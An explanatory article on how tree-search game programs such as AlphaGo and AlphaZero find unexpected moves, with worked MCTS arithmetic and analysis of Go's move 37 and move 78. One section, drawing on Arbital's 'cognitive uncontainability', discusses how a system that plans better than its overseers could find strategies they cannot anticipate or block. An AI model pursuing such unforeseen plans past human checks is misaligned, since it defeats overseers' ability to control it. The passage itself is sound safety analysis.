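# Game-playing programs that find strategies people had not found, and what they show about planning

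## The claim about search and the terms needed to judge it

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games choose each move by *search*, which means first working out possible sequences of moves and their results. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described most of the parts of such a search, and in 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue used one of the same general kind to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs did not reach that level in Go until March 2016, when AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (the Japanese relative of chess) without any human games to copy.

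AlphaGo's style of play attracted as much comment as its results. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) reports that commentators found a few of its moves highly surprising, and that some called them beautiful and creative. Human players have since studied its games for ideas. Such episodes have led to the general claim that a stronger search over an accurate model finds good options that people neither anticipate nor readily evaluate. A *model* here is whatever a planner uses to predict the result of an action. In a board game, the rules are a perfect model.

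The claim runs four statements together:

1. Experts did not expect the move.
2. Experts could not judge the move when they saw it.
3. The move was in fact better than what the experts would have played.
4. Search found the move, rather than something else.

A move can satisfy any one of these conditions and fail the rest, so each needs its own evidence. Recorded predictions, or a count of how often people play the move in such positions, are enough to show that experts did not expect it. It is harder to establish whether they could judge it, because someone has to show them the move without revealing the outcome and ask for an assessment. A commentator's surprise during a live broadcast is not such an assessment. Showing that the move was better requires a measure other than the program's own score. To attribute the move to search, one has to run the program without search and see whether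 it still plays the move.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, shows a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion. AlphaGo's search had predicted a particular reply to its move. Fan Hui played a different one, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted. This is one informal game, but it shows that a person can miss a move during play and still understand its merit afterwards.

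### Go and chess in outline

In both games two players take turns, with no dice and no hidden information, and one player's win is the other's loss. In chess each side starts with sixteen pieces on an 8 × 8 board, and the aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot stop. In Go the players place stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and the aim is to enclose more territory than the other side. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it. Plaat points out that the effects of a move are often harder for a program to foresee in Go than in chess. The capture of a queen changes the assessment of a chess position at once, and a program can detect it by looking a few moves ahead. The effect of a stone in Go often appears only long after the point where the search stops.

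A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides. For Go, Silver and colleagues give about 250 legal moves and 150 turns. With b legal moves per turn and d turns, there are about bᵈ possible sequences, or roughly 10¹²³ for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. Shannon had made the same calculation for chess with rounder figures. He assumed 30 moves a turn, which gives about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, and forty pairs, which gives 10¹²⁰ sequences. He wrote that a machine examining one sequence every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to calculate its first move, though the division gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) cites an estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

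A table listing the right move for every position would be no more practical. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so there are far fewer positions than sequences, but Plaat still estimates 10⁴⁷ positions for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. Checkers, with 10¹⁸, was just small enough for researchers to prove that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

Every chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw, because the game has no chance or hidden information and has to end. Shannon compared this to an existence theorem, since nobody has a practical method for telling which of the three a given position is. He imagined two perfect players who draw colours and look over the pieces, after which either one resigns or they agree a draw.

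This gives "better" an exact but rather coarse meaning. A move is good if it keeps the best result still available and bad if it doesn't. Two moves that both keep a forced win are equally good, however different they look to a person who has to play on from them. Outside the positions that computers have solved, "better" usually means, more loosely, that the move wins more often against opponents who make mistakes.

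### How a program copes with a tree it cannot finish

The *game tree* consists of all the positions reachable from the present one, joined by the moves that lead to them. In Shannon's miniature example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so nine positions lie two moves ahead. A formula scores each of them from White's point of view, and Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. If the lowest scores for White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, White plays the move that leads to +1. The formula was a rule of thumb that gave nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement.

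AlphaGo kept the tree and replaced the rule of thumb with neural networks. A *value network* estimates the likely result of the game from a position, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end. A *policy network* gives each legal move a probability before any search, called its *prior*, and the search uses the priors to decide which moves to examine first. AlphaGo used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows the game tree one line at a time and spends more effort on moves that look promising or have been little explored. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most often. A low prior makes a move less likely to be played, but the move can still be chosen if it looks good enough during the search.

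AlphaGo's first policy network learned to imitate strong players by training on 30 million positions from an online Go server. A copy of it then improved through *self-play*, training in which a program learns from games against itself. The copy played randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made its moves more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost. The value network learned to predict the winner of a game from a single position, using one position from each of 30 million self-play games.

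Self-play makes it harder to judge how much credit search deserves. With no search at all, the self-play policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. A network that strong might well produce an unfamiliar move without search. The contributions of the network and the search are even harder to separate in AlphaZero, because its policy network learns to match the search's output. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a successor program, MuZero, that is trained the same way. Switching off the search in such a program during a game doesn't remove what the network learned from earlier searches.

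In the claim, a "stronger" search is one that picks better moves in the time available, whether or not it examines more positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won a chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while evaluating about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's roughly 70 million.

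AlphaZero's model is "accurate" because its game engine computes the position after any legal move exactly, so errors never build up however far ahead the program looks. MuZero has to learn its model from experience, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learned model can be biased. More search during play helped MuZero much less in Atari video games than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that this was perhaps because the model was less accurate in Atari.

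### Rare moves, surprising moves and good moves

Rarity is how often people play a move in positions of that kind. The best-known figure is the estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, explains that the estimate came from the policy network trained to imitate people. It measures how likely a strong human was to play there, so it is not evidence that the move was good. If anything, a move that strong players almost never choose is usually a bad one.

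The one-in-ten-thousand figure is also less reliable than it sounds. The imitation network that Silver and colleagues published picked the expert's actual move 57% of the time, well ahead of the 44% that other research groups had managed, but it was hardly precise enough to estimate probabilities that small. A low prior in AlphaZero would mean something different, because AlphaZero's policy network never trained on human games.

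Surprise depends on the person and the moment. A move can be rare only because its position seldom arises, and still surprise nobody. A move can also surprise a player who knows it well. The *human repertoire*, meaning the moves and plans that strong human players know or would seriously consider, matters more for the claim. Suppose a grandmaster sees three sensible moves and the program plays the one she ranked third. Her prediction failed, but the move was within her repertoire. Failed predictions therefore do not show that a move was outside the repertoire, which would mean she would not have considered it at all.

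A person cannot predict every move of a program that plays better than they do. Yudkowsky (2015) explains why in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment and other subjects. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So if we already know that a program is stronger than a person, we learn nothing more from the fact that it sometimes departs from that person's predictions. Nor does unpredictability show that a program is stronger. A program might be unpredictable because it searches a region of possibilities that people handle badly, while being less competent than they are overall. The Arbital entry suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way.

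For quality, the usual measure is results over many games. An *Elo rating* is a scale of playing strength on which the rating difference predicts the expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. For a player who leads by D points the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

This is the formula in MetroWest Chess' *ratings risk and odds*, written for the stronger player. For a lead of 75 rating points, D/400 is 0.1875, 10 to the power −0.1875 is about 0.649, and E is 1/1.649, or about 0.606. The stronger player would then score about 61 points over a hundred games, which could come from 61 wins and 39 losses, or from 22 wins, 78 draws and no losses. The rating table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives 0.60 for the same lead. A lead of 230 rating points gives 0.79.

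A rating difference is good evidence that one player is better than another, but not that any particular move was good, since a program could gain 75 points just by blundering less often in ordinary positions. Lee Sedol lost the game in which move 37 appeared, but he also lost three of the other four, so that loss is weak evidence that the move was strong.

### The step from the board to the world

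Chess and Go are *closed games*, meaning tasks with fixed, fully known rules, a fixed set of moves and a defined result. Shannon chose chess partly because both the allowed moves and the goal were "sharply defined". He hoped work on it would help with harder problems, from telephone routing to translation and strategic decisions in simplified military operations. *Open-world planning* is planning where the rules, the possible actions and the measure of success are only partly known. All four statements could be true of Go without settling whether the claim about search also holds for open-world planning. One obstacle, according to Schrittwieser and colleagues, was that earlier planning programs needed the rules or an accurate simulator, which kept them from direct use in robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants.

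People who study the risks of advanced AI care about this step because people can't block a plan that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict sharply what it can and cannot do. His example is a chess program playing a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it will not reach out and upset the board. An overseer who relies on a list of forbidden actions is in the same position as the novice on the board if the system plans better than the overseer.

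The overseer could instead inspect each plan before it goes ahead. That works as long as people can recognise a good or a harmful plan, as Fan Hui recognised the better reply. The Arbital entry uses the term "strong" uncontainability only for cases where they cannot. For example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution if nobody ran the machine or explained it.

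A companion entry, *strong uncontainability*, concedes that this claim fails for tic-tac-toe, which people can play perfectly. The case for it elsewhere rests partly on rich domains that are only partly understood, such as human psychology, and partly on history, since the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth. Board games resemble these examples only in part, because the eleventh-century householder lacks a fact about physics, while a grandmaster who faces AlphaZero knows all the rules but has not worked out all their consequences.

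## How tree search arrives at moves people would not consider

When a chess program plays a move that a grandmaster would not have considered, it has either followed the consequences further than she would or examined a move she would have ruled out at a glance. *Minimax*, the method behind Shannon's nine-position example, examines every legal move. At any depth, it works backwards from the scores of the final positions, taking the highest score where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is.

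### Minimax on a small tree

Shannon's example stopped after one move and one reply. A program that searches one move further can prefer a move that looks like a blunder. In the following made-up position, White can take a pawn or leave a rook where Black can capture it. The scores count material in pawns from White's point of view.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score after the reply | Best score after White's next move |
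|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | Recapture | 0 | 0 |
| Take the pawn | Play elsewhere | +1 | +1 |
| Offer the rook | Capture it | −5 | Checkmate |
| Offer the rook | Decline | 0 | +2 |

If the program stops after Black's reply, the lowest scores are 0 for taking the pawn and −5 for offering the rook, so it takes the pawn. If it looks one move further, it finds that capturing the rook allows checkmate. Black's best reply is therefore to decline the rook, which leaves White at +2, so the program now offers it. A person who stopped at −5 would not have seen the checkmate.

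Full minimax treats every legal move alike, so it is limited only by how far ahead it looks and how accurately it scores the final positions. Chess programs look further ahead by using *alpha-beta pruning*, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an alternative already examined. Pruning never changes the result, and at best it reduces the number of positions examined to about its square root, which lets the program look twice as far ahead with the same computation.

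Other shortcuts are less safe. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* lists several that Stockfish used, including one that assumes passing would be worse than any real move, which is false in the occasional position where a player would rather not move. Stockfish also applied its scoring formula only to "quiet" positions, after a separate search had played out any captures and checks. Otherwise it might stop counting halfway through an exchange, as the two-move search did with the rook.

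### Monte Carlo tree search, one simulation at a time

With 250 legal moves per turn, looking just four moves ahead in Go means examining about 4 billion positions, so Go programs turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom named in 2006. The version below comes from AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Each *simulation* adds one position to the tree:

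1. *Select.* From the present position the program follows the move with the highest selection score, does the same in the resulting position, and continues until it reaches a position outside the tree.
2. *Expand.* It adds that position to the tree and gives each legal move there a prior from the policy network.
3. *Evaluate.* The value network estimates the result from the new position. If the game is over there, the rules give the result exactly.
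4. *Back up.* The program carries that value back along the path, adding one visit to each move on it and updating each move's average. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the value changes sides at every step.

After the last simulation, the program plays the most-visited move, as AlphaGo did. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

The selection score of a move is

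score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average of the values backed up through the move so far, and P is the move's prior. N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which gives a bonus to moves with a high prior and few visits. The bonus shrinks each time the program visits the move and grows slowly while the program visits others.

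Because Q is an average, it can be slow to reflect a single strong reply. Suppose a move allows twenty replies. Nineteen leave the player who made the move with a value of 0.7, and one wins at once for the opponent, leaving 0. Minimax scores the move at 0. If the search has visited all the replies equally often, the average is 0.665, and it falls towards 0 only as the visits concentrate on the winning reply. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, cite earlier work arguing that the method tended to misjudge chess positions with such "shallow traps". Plaat notes that all the strong chess and shogi programs before AlphaZero used alpha-beta search.

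Playing the most-visited move helps the program avoid choosing a move because of one bad estimate, which can give a move visited only once a high average score. A move visited thousands of times has kept its high score while the program looked for replies to it.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues follow one of AlphaZero's searches, from a game against Stockfish, as it grows from 100 simulations to a million. On its thirtieth move, AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but finally pushed another to d5.

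Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) discuss a position in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* where they expect most players to capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1, to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The main line they print from its search runs for fifteen moves, counting both sides, and ends with the verdict that White is better. A player looking for a forcing move could easily pass over a queen move whose benefit comes so many moves later.

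### How long a good move can go unnoticed

The priors decide which moves get a hearing. The following example is illustrative, with values running from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Move A is the natural move. It has a prior of 0.5, and every visit to it returns 0.50. Move B is better and returns 0.60 on every visit, but its prior is low. Let c be 5, count an untried move as 0, and leave all other legal moves aside. As long as the program has visited only A, the scores are

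A: 0.50 + 2.5 · √N / (1 + N)

B: 0 + 5 · P · √N

where P is B's prior. If that prior is 1%, then after 100 simulations A's score is about 0.75 and B's is 0.50. B's score overtakes after 187 simulations, when both are about 0.68, and the program tries B for the first time. B does well, but A still has a large bonus from its prior, so B becomes the most-visited move only after about 2,400 simulations.

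If B's prior is instead 0.01%, the one in ten thousand that DeepMind's engineers estimated for move 37, the program first tries B after about 1.01 million simulations. By then A's bonus has almost vanished, so the program visits only B after that, and B passes A in visits at about 2.02 million simulations. The number of simulations before the first visit grows roughly with the inverse square of the prior, so a prior one hundred times lower can require thousands of times more search.

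With these settings, a search of 1,600 simulations never tries a move whose prior is below about 0.3%. In a match, at 80,000 positions a second and a minute per move, AlphaZero examined nearly 5 million positions for each move, enough to find B when B is a move in the position on the board. But N counts only the visits to the position where the choice arises. If B is the key move several turns into a line that receives 1% of the visits, that position gets about 48,000 visits, too few for the program to try B.

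The results depend heavily on the value given to an untried move, and accounts differ on which value AlphaZero used. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, from the open-source chess project Leela Chess Zero, gives it as a draw. An earlier post from the project, Lc0 (2018), reported, based on DeepMind's published pseudocode, that AlphaZero counted untried moves as losses, as the example does. A program could also start them at the parent's value, the average result of the search so far in that position, which is 0.50 here.

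| B's prior | Untried moves start at | First tried after | Most visited after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 187 | about 2,400 |
| 1% | parent's value | about 50 | about 2,400 |
| 0.01% | 0 | about 1.01 million | about 2.02 million |
| 0.01% | parent's value | about 5,000 | about 10,000 |

One setting, the value assigned to untried moves, changes the number of simulations needed before the program first tries the move with a 0.01% prior by a factor of two hundred. Lc0 starts from the parent's value and subtracts an amount that grows as the search covers more of the total prior, on the reasoning that moves with lower priors are probably worse. If that deduction were 0.2, the program would first try the 0.01% move after about 170,000 simulations.

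The constant c matters too. The Lc0 project reported that with a fixed c, its program tended to get stuck on one move in very long searches. AlphaZero's c grew during the search, starting from 2.5 by Lc0's account, so the 5 used here favors B more than AlphaZero's value would early in the search.

The program may not play B even after finding it. In the 0.01% case with untried moves at 0, the search would keep playing A for about a million simulations because A has more visits, even though it values B at 0.60 and A at 0.50. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) identifies this lag as a weakness of visit counts. It proposes choosing moves from a distribution that maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior, with the penalty shrinking as simulations accumulate. In the example, this formula gives B a probability of about 97%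 just after its first visit. This helps only if the first evaluation of B is right, since the formula would react just as fast to a mistaken one.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) interprets this distribution as the one that makes the selection scores of all moves equal. The distribution agrees with visit counts as the number of simulations approaches infinity.

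Search alone may never reach a move that its prior rates as very unlikely. If a program's prior comes from human games, these moves include many that people would dismiss. AlphaGo was such a program because, as Dean explains, its search took move suggestions from the network trained to imitate people.

### Training the priors on the results of search

AlphaGo Zero learns its priors, the probabilities its network assigns to moves before a search, through self-play. The network starts with random weights, and the program runs a search before every move. For each position, the program stores the share of search visits each move received and the game's eventual winner. Training adjusts the network to predict both, and the improved network guides the searches in the next round of games. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because it usually selects much stronger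 moves than the priors alone would.

The quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. In the first term, z is the actual result, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. In the second, π(a) is the share of visits that move a received and p(a) is the network's prior for it. If a move received 40% of the visits and its prior was 1%, it contributes 1.84 to the sum. Raising the prior to 40% reduces that to 0.37.

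Moves A and B illustrate how fast this could work. With a prior of 1%, B is not yet the most-visited move after 1,600 simulations, but it has about 40% of the visits, and that share becomes the network's target. If the network learned each target perfectly and nothing else changed, B's prior would rise from 1% to 40% in the first round, and to 59%, 74% and 85% in the next three. Real training is slower because one network has to fit many positions at once. AlphaGo Zero's first run took 4.9 million games over about three days.

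The loop can also reinforce a mistake. If B's prior is 0.01% and the search counts untried moves as losses, it never tries B in 1,600 simulations. B's training target is then zero, so training pushes the prior even lower. Grill and colleagues also note that the target improves only for moves that the search has sampled at least once.

AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors so that the search also tries moves the network considers unlikely. The noise makes up a quarter of each prior in the position on the board. If a good move has a prior of 0.01% and the noise gives it a share of 4%, its prior rises to about 1%, and the search can discover that the move is good. For the first 30 moves of each training game, the program also picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so a move with 40% of the visits is played about 40% of the time.

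In AlphaGo Zero, each new network played 400 games against the current best network and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continuously.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and Silver and colleagues compared its network with an identical one trained on human games. On a set of professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched the move played in 54.3% of positions. The self-trained network matched only 49.0%, yet it defeated the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. A larger self-trained version, trained for 40 days, matched 51.3%, so more training and a bigger network did not necessarily move the program further from human play.

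In chess, AlphaZero arrived at the common human openings by itself and played them often in training. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other.

### What theory guarantees

The standard proof concerns UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo tree search that uses no priors. Its selection score is Q + c · √(log N / n). The second term, a bonus, is infinite for a move with no visits, so the program tries every move at least once. Nguyen and Ramanujan credit Kocsis and Szepesvári with proving in 2006 that UCT identifies the best move in the limit. The value lost by choosing inferior moves along the way grows only logarithmically with the number of simulations.

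AlphaZero uses a different formula, which Grill and colleagues describe as handcrafted. Like UCT, it gives any move with a prior above zero a bonus that grows without bound while the program doesn't try that move, so the program always comes back to it eventually. Grill and colleagues also show that the prior's influence fades roughly as 1/√N, so the choice depends more and more on the values found by search.

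All this assumes exact rules. With an inaccurate model, a search can converge on the best move in the wrong game.

Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that, in the worst case, the time UCT needs to converge on the best move grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. A complete minimax search of chess would also find the best move, but Shannon's arithmetic shows that such a search is impractical. Theorems about convergence can't establish whether the move AlphaZero chose after a million simulations is right.

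Theory does not imply that people will overlook the best move, and some odd-looking moves may be no better than natural ones. AlphaGo Zero's training counted a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty, so when several moves would win, that scoring did not favor the one a person would find natural.

### When looking deeper makes the choice worse

Around 1980, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper minimax searches led to worse decisions, an effect now known as *lookahead pathology*. In these games, the value of each final position was independent of the values of its neighbours. The program's evaluations were also imperfect, and minimax can magnify their errors.

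Searching deeper can make a program misjudge more positions, as a small calculation shows. In an illustrative tree, every position has two moves, and 62% of positions at each level are wins for the player to move, independently of one another. (With two moves per position, this is the only proportion that stays the same from level to level.) The evaluation is assumed to get 10% of positions wrong at every depth. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent, so an error in either of them makes it look won. A search one move deep therefore misjudges 19% of lost positions, but only about 7% of won ones. Overall, it misjudges 11.7% of positions, compared with 10% for no search. The error rate rises to 14.1% at two moves and 16.0% at three.

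In chess, unlike in such a tree, neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, because a player who is a rook ahead is usually still ahead a few moves later. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, later work found that this kind of correlation was enough to remove the pathology from minimax. Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the pathology was strongest in games with many possible moves per turn, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation that takes only a few distinct values. They found that it was not widespread in real games, though it appeared in certain parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a board game played with seeds.

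Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether Monte Carlo tree search can have the same problem. They generated games in which a player with a winning position always has one move that keeps the win, while each other move loses it with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. For each combination of settings, they created 500 games and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 simulations. When the critical rate was 1, more search eventually led to worse choices under every setting they tried. At 0.9, the problem depended on the settings and was worst when there were many moves per turn and the search spread its visits widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

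Averaging explains much of this pathology. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, about two thirds of the deep positions where the first player is to move are wins for that player, whether the first move was right or wrong. A search that spreads its visits evenly therefore gets nearly the same average for both first moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that the pathology can occur even with perfect evaluations, but their proof needs a very large exploration constant, about 8,500 for a budget of 1,000 simulations. In their experiments, the pathology appeared at much lower values.

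In chess, 40–50% of the sampled positions had an estimated critical rate above 0.9. This probably overstates how unforgiving chess is, because the estimate left out draws and counted a position as won or lost according to the sign of Stockfish's score. A slip from a tiny advantage to a tiny disadvantage therefore counted as turning a win into a loss.

Results from actual play suggest that the problem is largely absent from chess and Go. AlphaZero and Stockfish both played better chess with more thinking time, and AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with its search than without it. These are average results, so there may still be individual positions where more search leads to a worse move. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave the question of real-world domains to future work, and advise anyone using UCT to plot how its decisions change with the number of simulations before relying on it.

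## Reported discoveries in Go, chess and backgammon

The move people most often cite as a machine's discovery came on 10 March 2016, in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the right side of the board, diagonally next to a white stone Lee had just played.

Go players call this a *shoulder hit*. The stone goes on the side nearer the centre and presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. It usually goes on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. The opponent gets some safe territory along the edge, and the player who makes the move gets a row of stones facing the centre. Lee's stone was already on the fourth line, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. This offered Lee a wider strip of territory than usual, which was too much by the conventions of the time.

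### How people reacted to move 37

Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, was commentating live in English when Move 37 was played. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought somebody had relayed the move wrongly. In *What was so great about Move 37*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a viewer recalls that the commentators first suspected a misplaced stone, then didn't understand the move, then called it bad, and only later changed their minds. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some people thought it was a glitch. Redmond later called the move creative and unique. Lee, who had two hours of thinking time before overtime, spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply.

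Experts did not expect the move, but it is less clear that they were unable to judge it. The commentators had only a few minutes to assess it while entertaining an audience. They had also watched the program beat Lee the day before, so when they changed their minds, they may have been responding to its reputation as much as to the position.

### What the one-in-ten-thousand estimate measures

After the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, announced that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37, citing "our data" without naming a network. Dean attributed the number to the imitation network, which is the natural interpretation.

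Most of the people that network imitated were not at Lee's level. The published version was trained on positions from about 160,000 games on the KGS server between players ranked there from 6 to 9 dan, most of them strong amateurs. DeepMind improved the network before the match in Seoul, so the published details may not describe the exact network that produced the estimate. Either way, the estimate does not measure what a leading professional with two hours on the clock would consider.

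A probability of 1 in 10,000 is also less remarkable than it sounds. Before move 37 there were 36 stones on the board and 325 empty points, most of them useless to play. Suppose the 25 most plausible moves share 97% of the probability. The other 300 then share 3%, an average of 1 in 10,000 each. Every position would then offer hundreds of moves about as improbable as move 37, and a human player would choose one of them about three times in every hundred turns. Move 37 is interesting because nearly all such moves are bad, yet a program strong enough to beat Lee chose it.

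### Was it a good move?

In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), describes AlphaGo's move 37 as "decisive". He says the stone turned out, about a hundred moves later, to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind also calls the move pivotal.

An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game when it was played, called the shoulder hit rare and intriguing, but he also called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. He gave special praise to AlphaGo's moves 151, 157 and 159. Lee, however, said afterwards that he had never felt ahead. According to American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was leading. Because people disagreed about who was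 ahead, their accounts cannot establish how much the shoulder hit contributed to the result.

Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, written on the day of the game, explains move 37, a shoulder hit, in terms of AlphaGo's earlier moves. At move 15 AlphaGo had played a *peep*, a stone that threatens to cut the opponent's stones apart. Professionals usually play this one much later, and only after extending along the bottom edge. AlphaGo added another stone at move 29, and in Kierulf's view the shoulder hit then made these stones work together, even leaving AlphaGo with ten points of territory there. On this reading, move 37 owed much of its value to earlier stones that a human player would not have placed at that stage.

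Stronger programs have since analyzed the game. One is KataGo, an open-source program that learns from self-play and that many strong players train with. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

In the *What was so great about Move 37* discussion, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, says that the engine's evaluation barely changes across move 37 and the moves around it, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had alternatives that were about equally good. Another contributor reports that newer engines rate move 37 as very good but not the best, and that KataGo rates Lee's reply as the best available.

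KataGo may misjudge some of the same positions as AlphaGo, since both rely on networks trained through self-play. But its analysis is much better evidence of the move's quality than AlphaGo's win is. The analysis supports the view that professionals in 2016 were wrong to rule the move out, but it does not support calling the move "decisive".

### How much search had to do with it

Wu also reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25% before any search, which leaves little for the search to discover. AlphaGo started from a far lower prior, and the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable* points out that the move must have received a very high value during the search to make up for it. That value came partly from the value network and partly from *rollouts*, in which a fast and much weaker policy played the game to the end from the position under examination.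 The search was also partly random, so the same program might have chosen a different move on another run.

In 2016, search probably did raise the move's ranking, because the evaluation of the resulting positions outweighed a network that imitated people. This is different from reading out a hundred moves to find a win, as people often imagine such programs do. Wu doubts that anyone could find move 37 by calculation alone. There are no sharp tactics to solve, and the shapes that each variation produces are obvious. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves, and he expects that neither people nor programs can do this by brute force.

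Move 167 also baffled commentators. It looked like a plain mistake and seemed to give Lee a chance of winning. But AlphaGo, like AlphaGo Zero, ignored the margin of victory. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. An Younggil suggested that its slack-looking moves might be better understood as declarations of victory. A player can make sense of such a move by knowing what the program maximises, without looking further ahead than usual.

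### Move 78, the human counterpart

Lee had lost the first three games, and with them the match, before the fourth on 13 March. Playing White, he took territory in the corners and along the edges while AlphaGo built up influence in the centre, which he then invaded. By about move 75, the commentators had begun to think his position was lost. With move 78, he wedged a stone between two black ones in the middle of the board. Gu Li, another leading professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all.

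Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) described a brilliant move by Lee, followed by a mistake from AlphaGo at move 79. AlphaGo then still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate dropped sharply at move 87, and the program went on to play a series of very bad moves. It was set to resign once its estimate fell below 20%, and did so after move 180.

The company's estimate for move 78 was also 1 in 10,000. In an online thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a strong amateur recalls Hassabis giving an even lower probability. The amateur infers that few of the lines AlphaGo examined before Lee played the wedge would have included it. Low priors are again a weakness, here in predicting the opponent's moves.

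According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, cancelled the following day's activities so that the team could find out what had gone wrong. They looked for bugs and found none. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou told IT Brew that the problem was simply that Lee had come up with an ingenious move.

Move 78 may not have been a winning move. In June 2016 Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, said that the team had since fixed the weakness and that the new version kept Black's advantage after move 78. If he was right, the wedge should have failed against the best reply, which AlphaGo did not find. It still decided the game, unlike move 37, which seems to have been sound but to have changed little.

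Move 78 also shows that a low probability estimate does not mean people cannot find a move. A person found it at the board, under time pressure, although the imitation network gave it almost no chance of being played.

### AlphaGo Zero and the corner sequences

Openings recur, so researchers can count what a program does in them across many games. They cannot do this for moves 37 and 78, because those positions will never come up again. In Go, the most familiar opening patterns are the *joseki*, sequences of moves in a corner that players regard as giving both sides a fair result. Professionals have refined them over centuries and learn many of them by heart.

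AlphaGo Zero started without any knowledge of joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports when each of five well-known joseki first appeared in self-play and how often the program played them afterwards. It played some of them less often later in training. The paper also shows which corner sequence the program played most often at different stages. After 10 hours, this sequence began with a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it was the *3-3 invasion*, in which a player places a stone three lines from both edges, underneath an enemy stone that guards the corner. Human professionals also play this invasion, but AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and played that more often.

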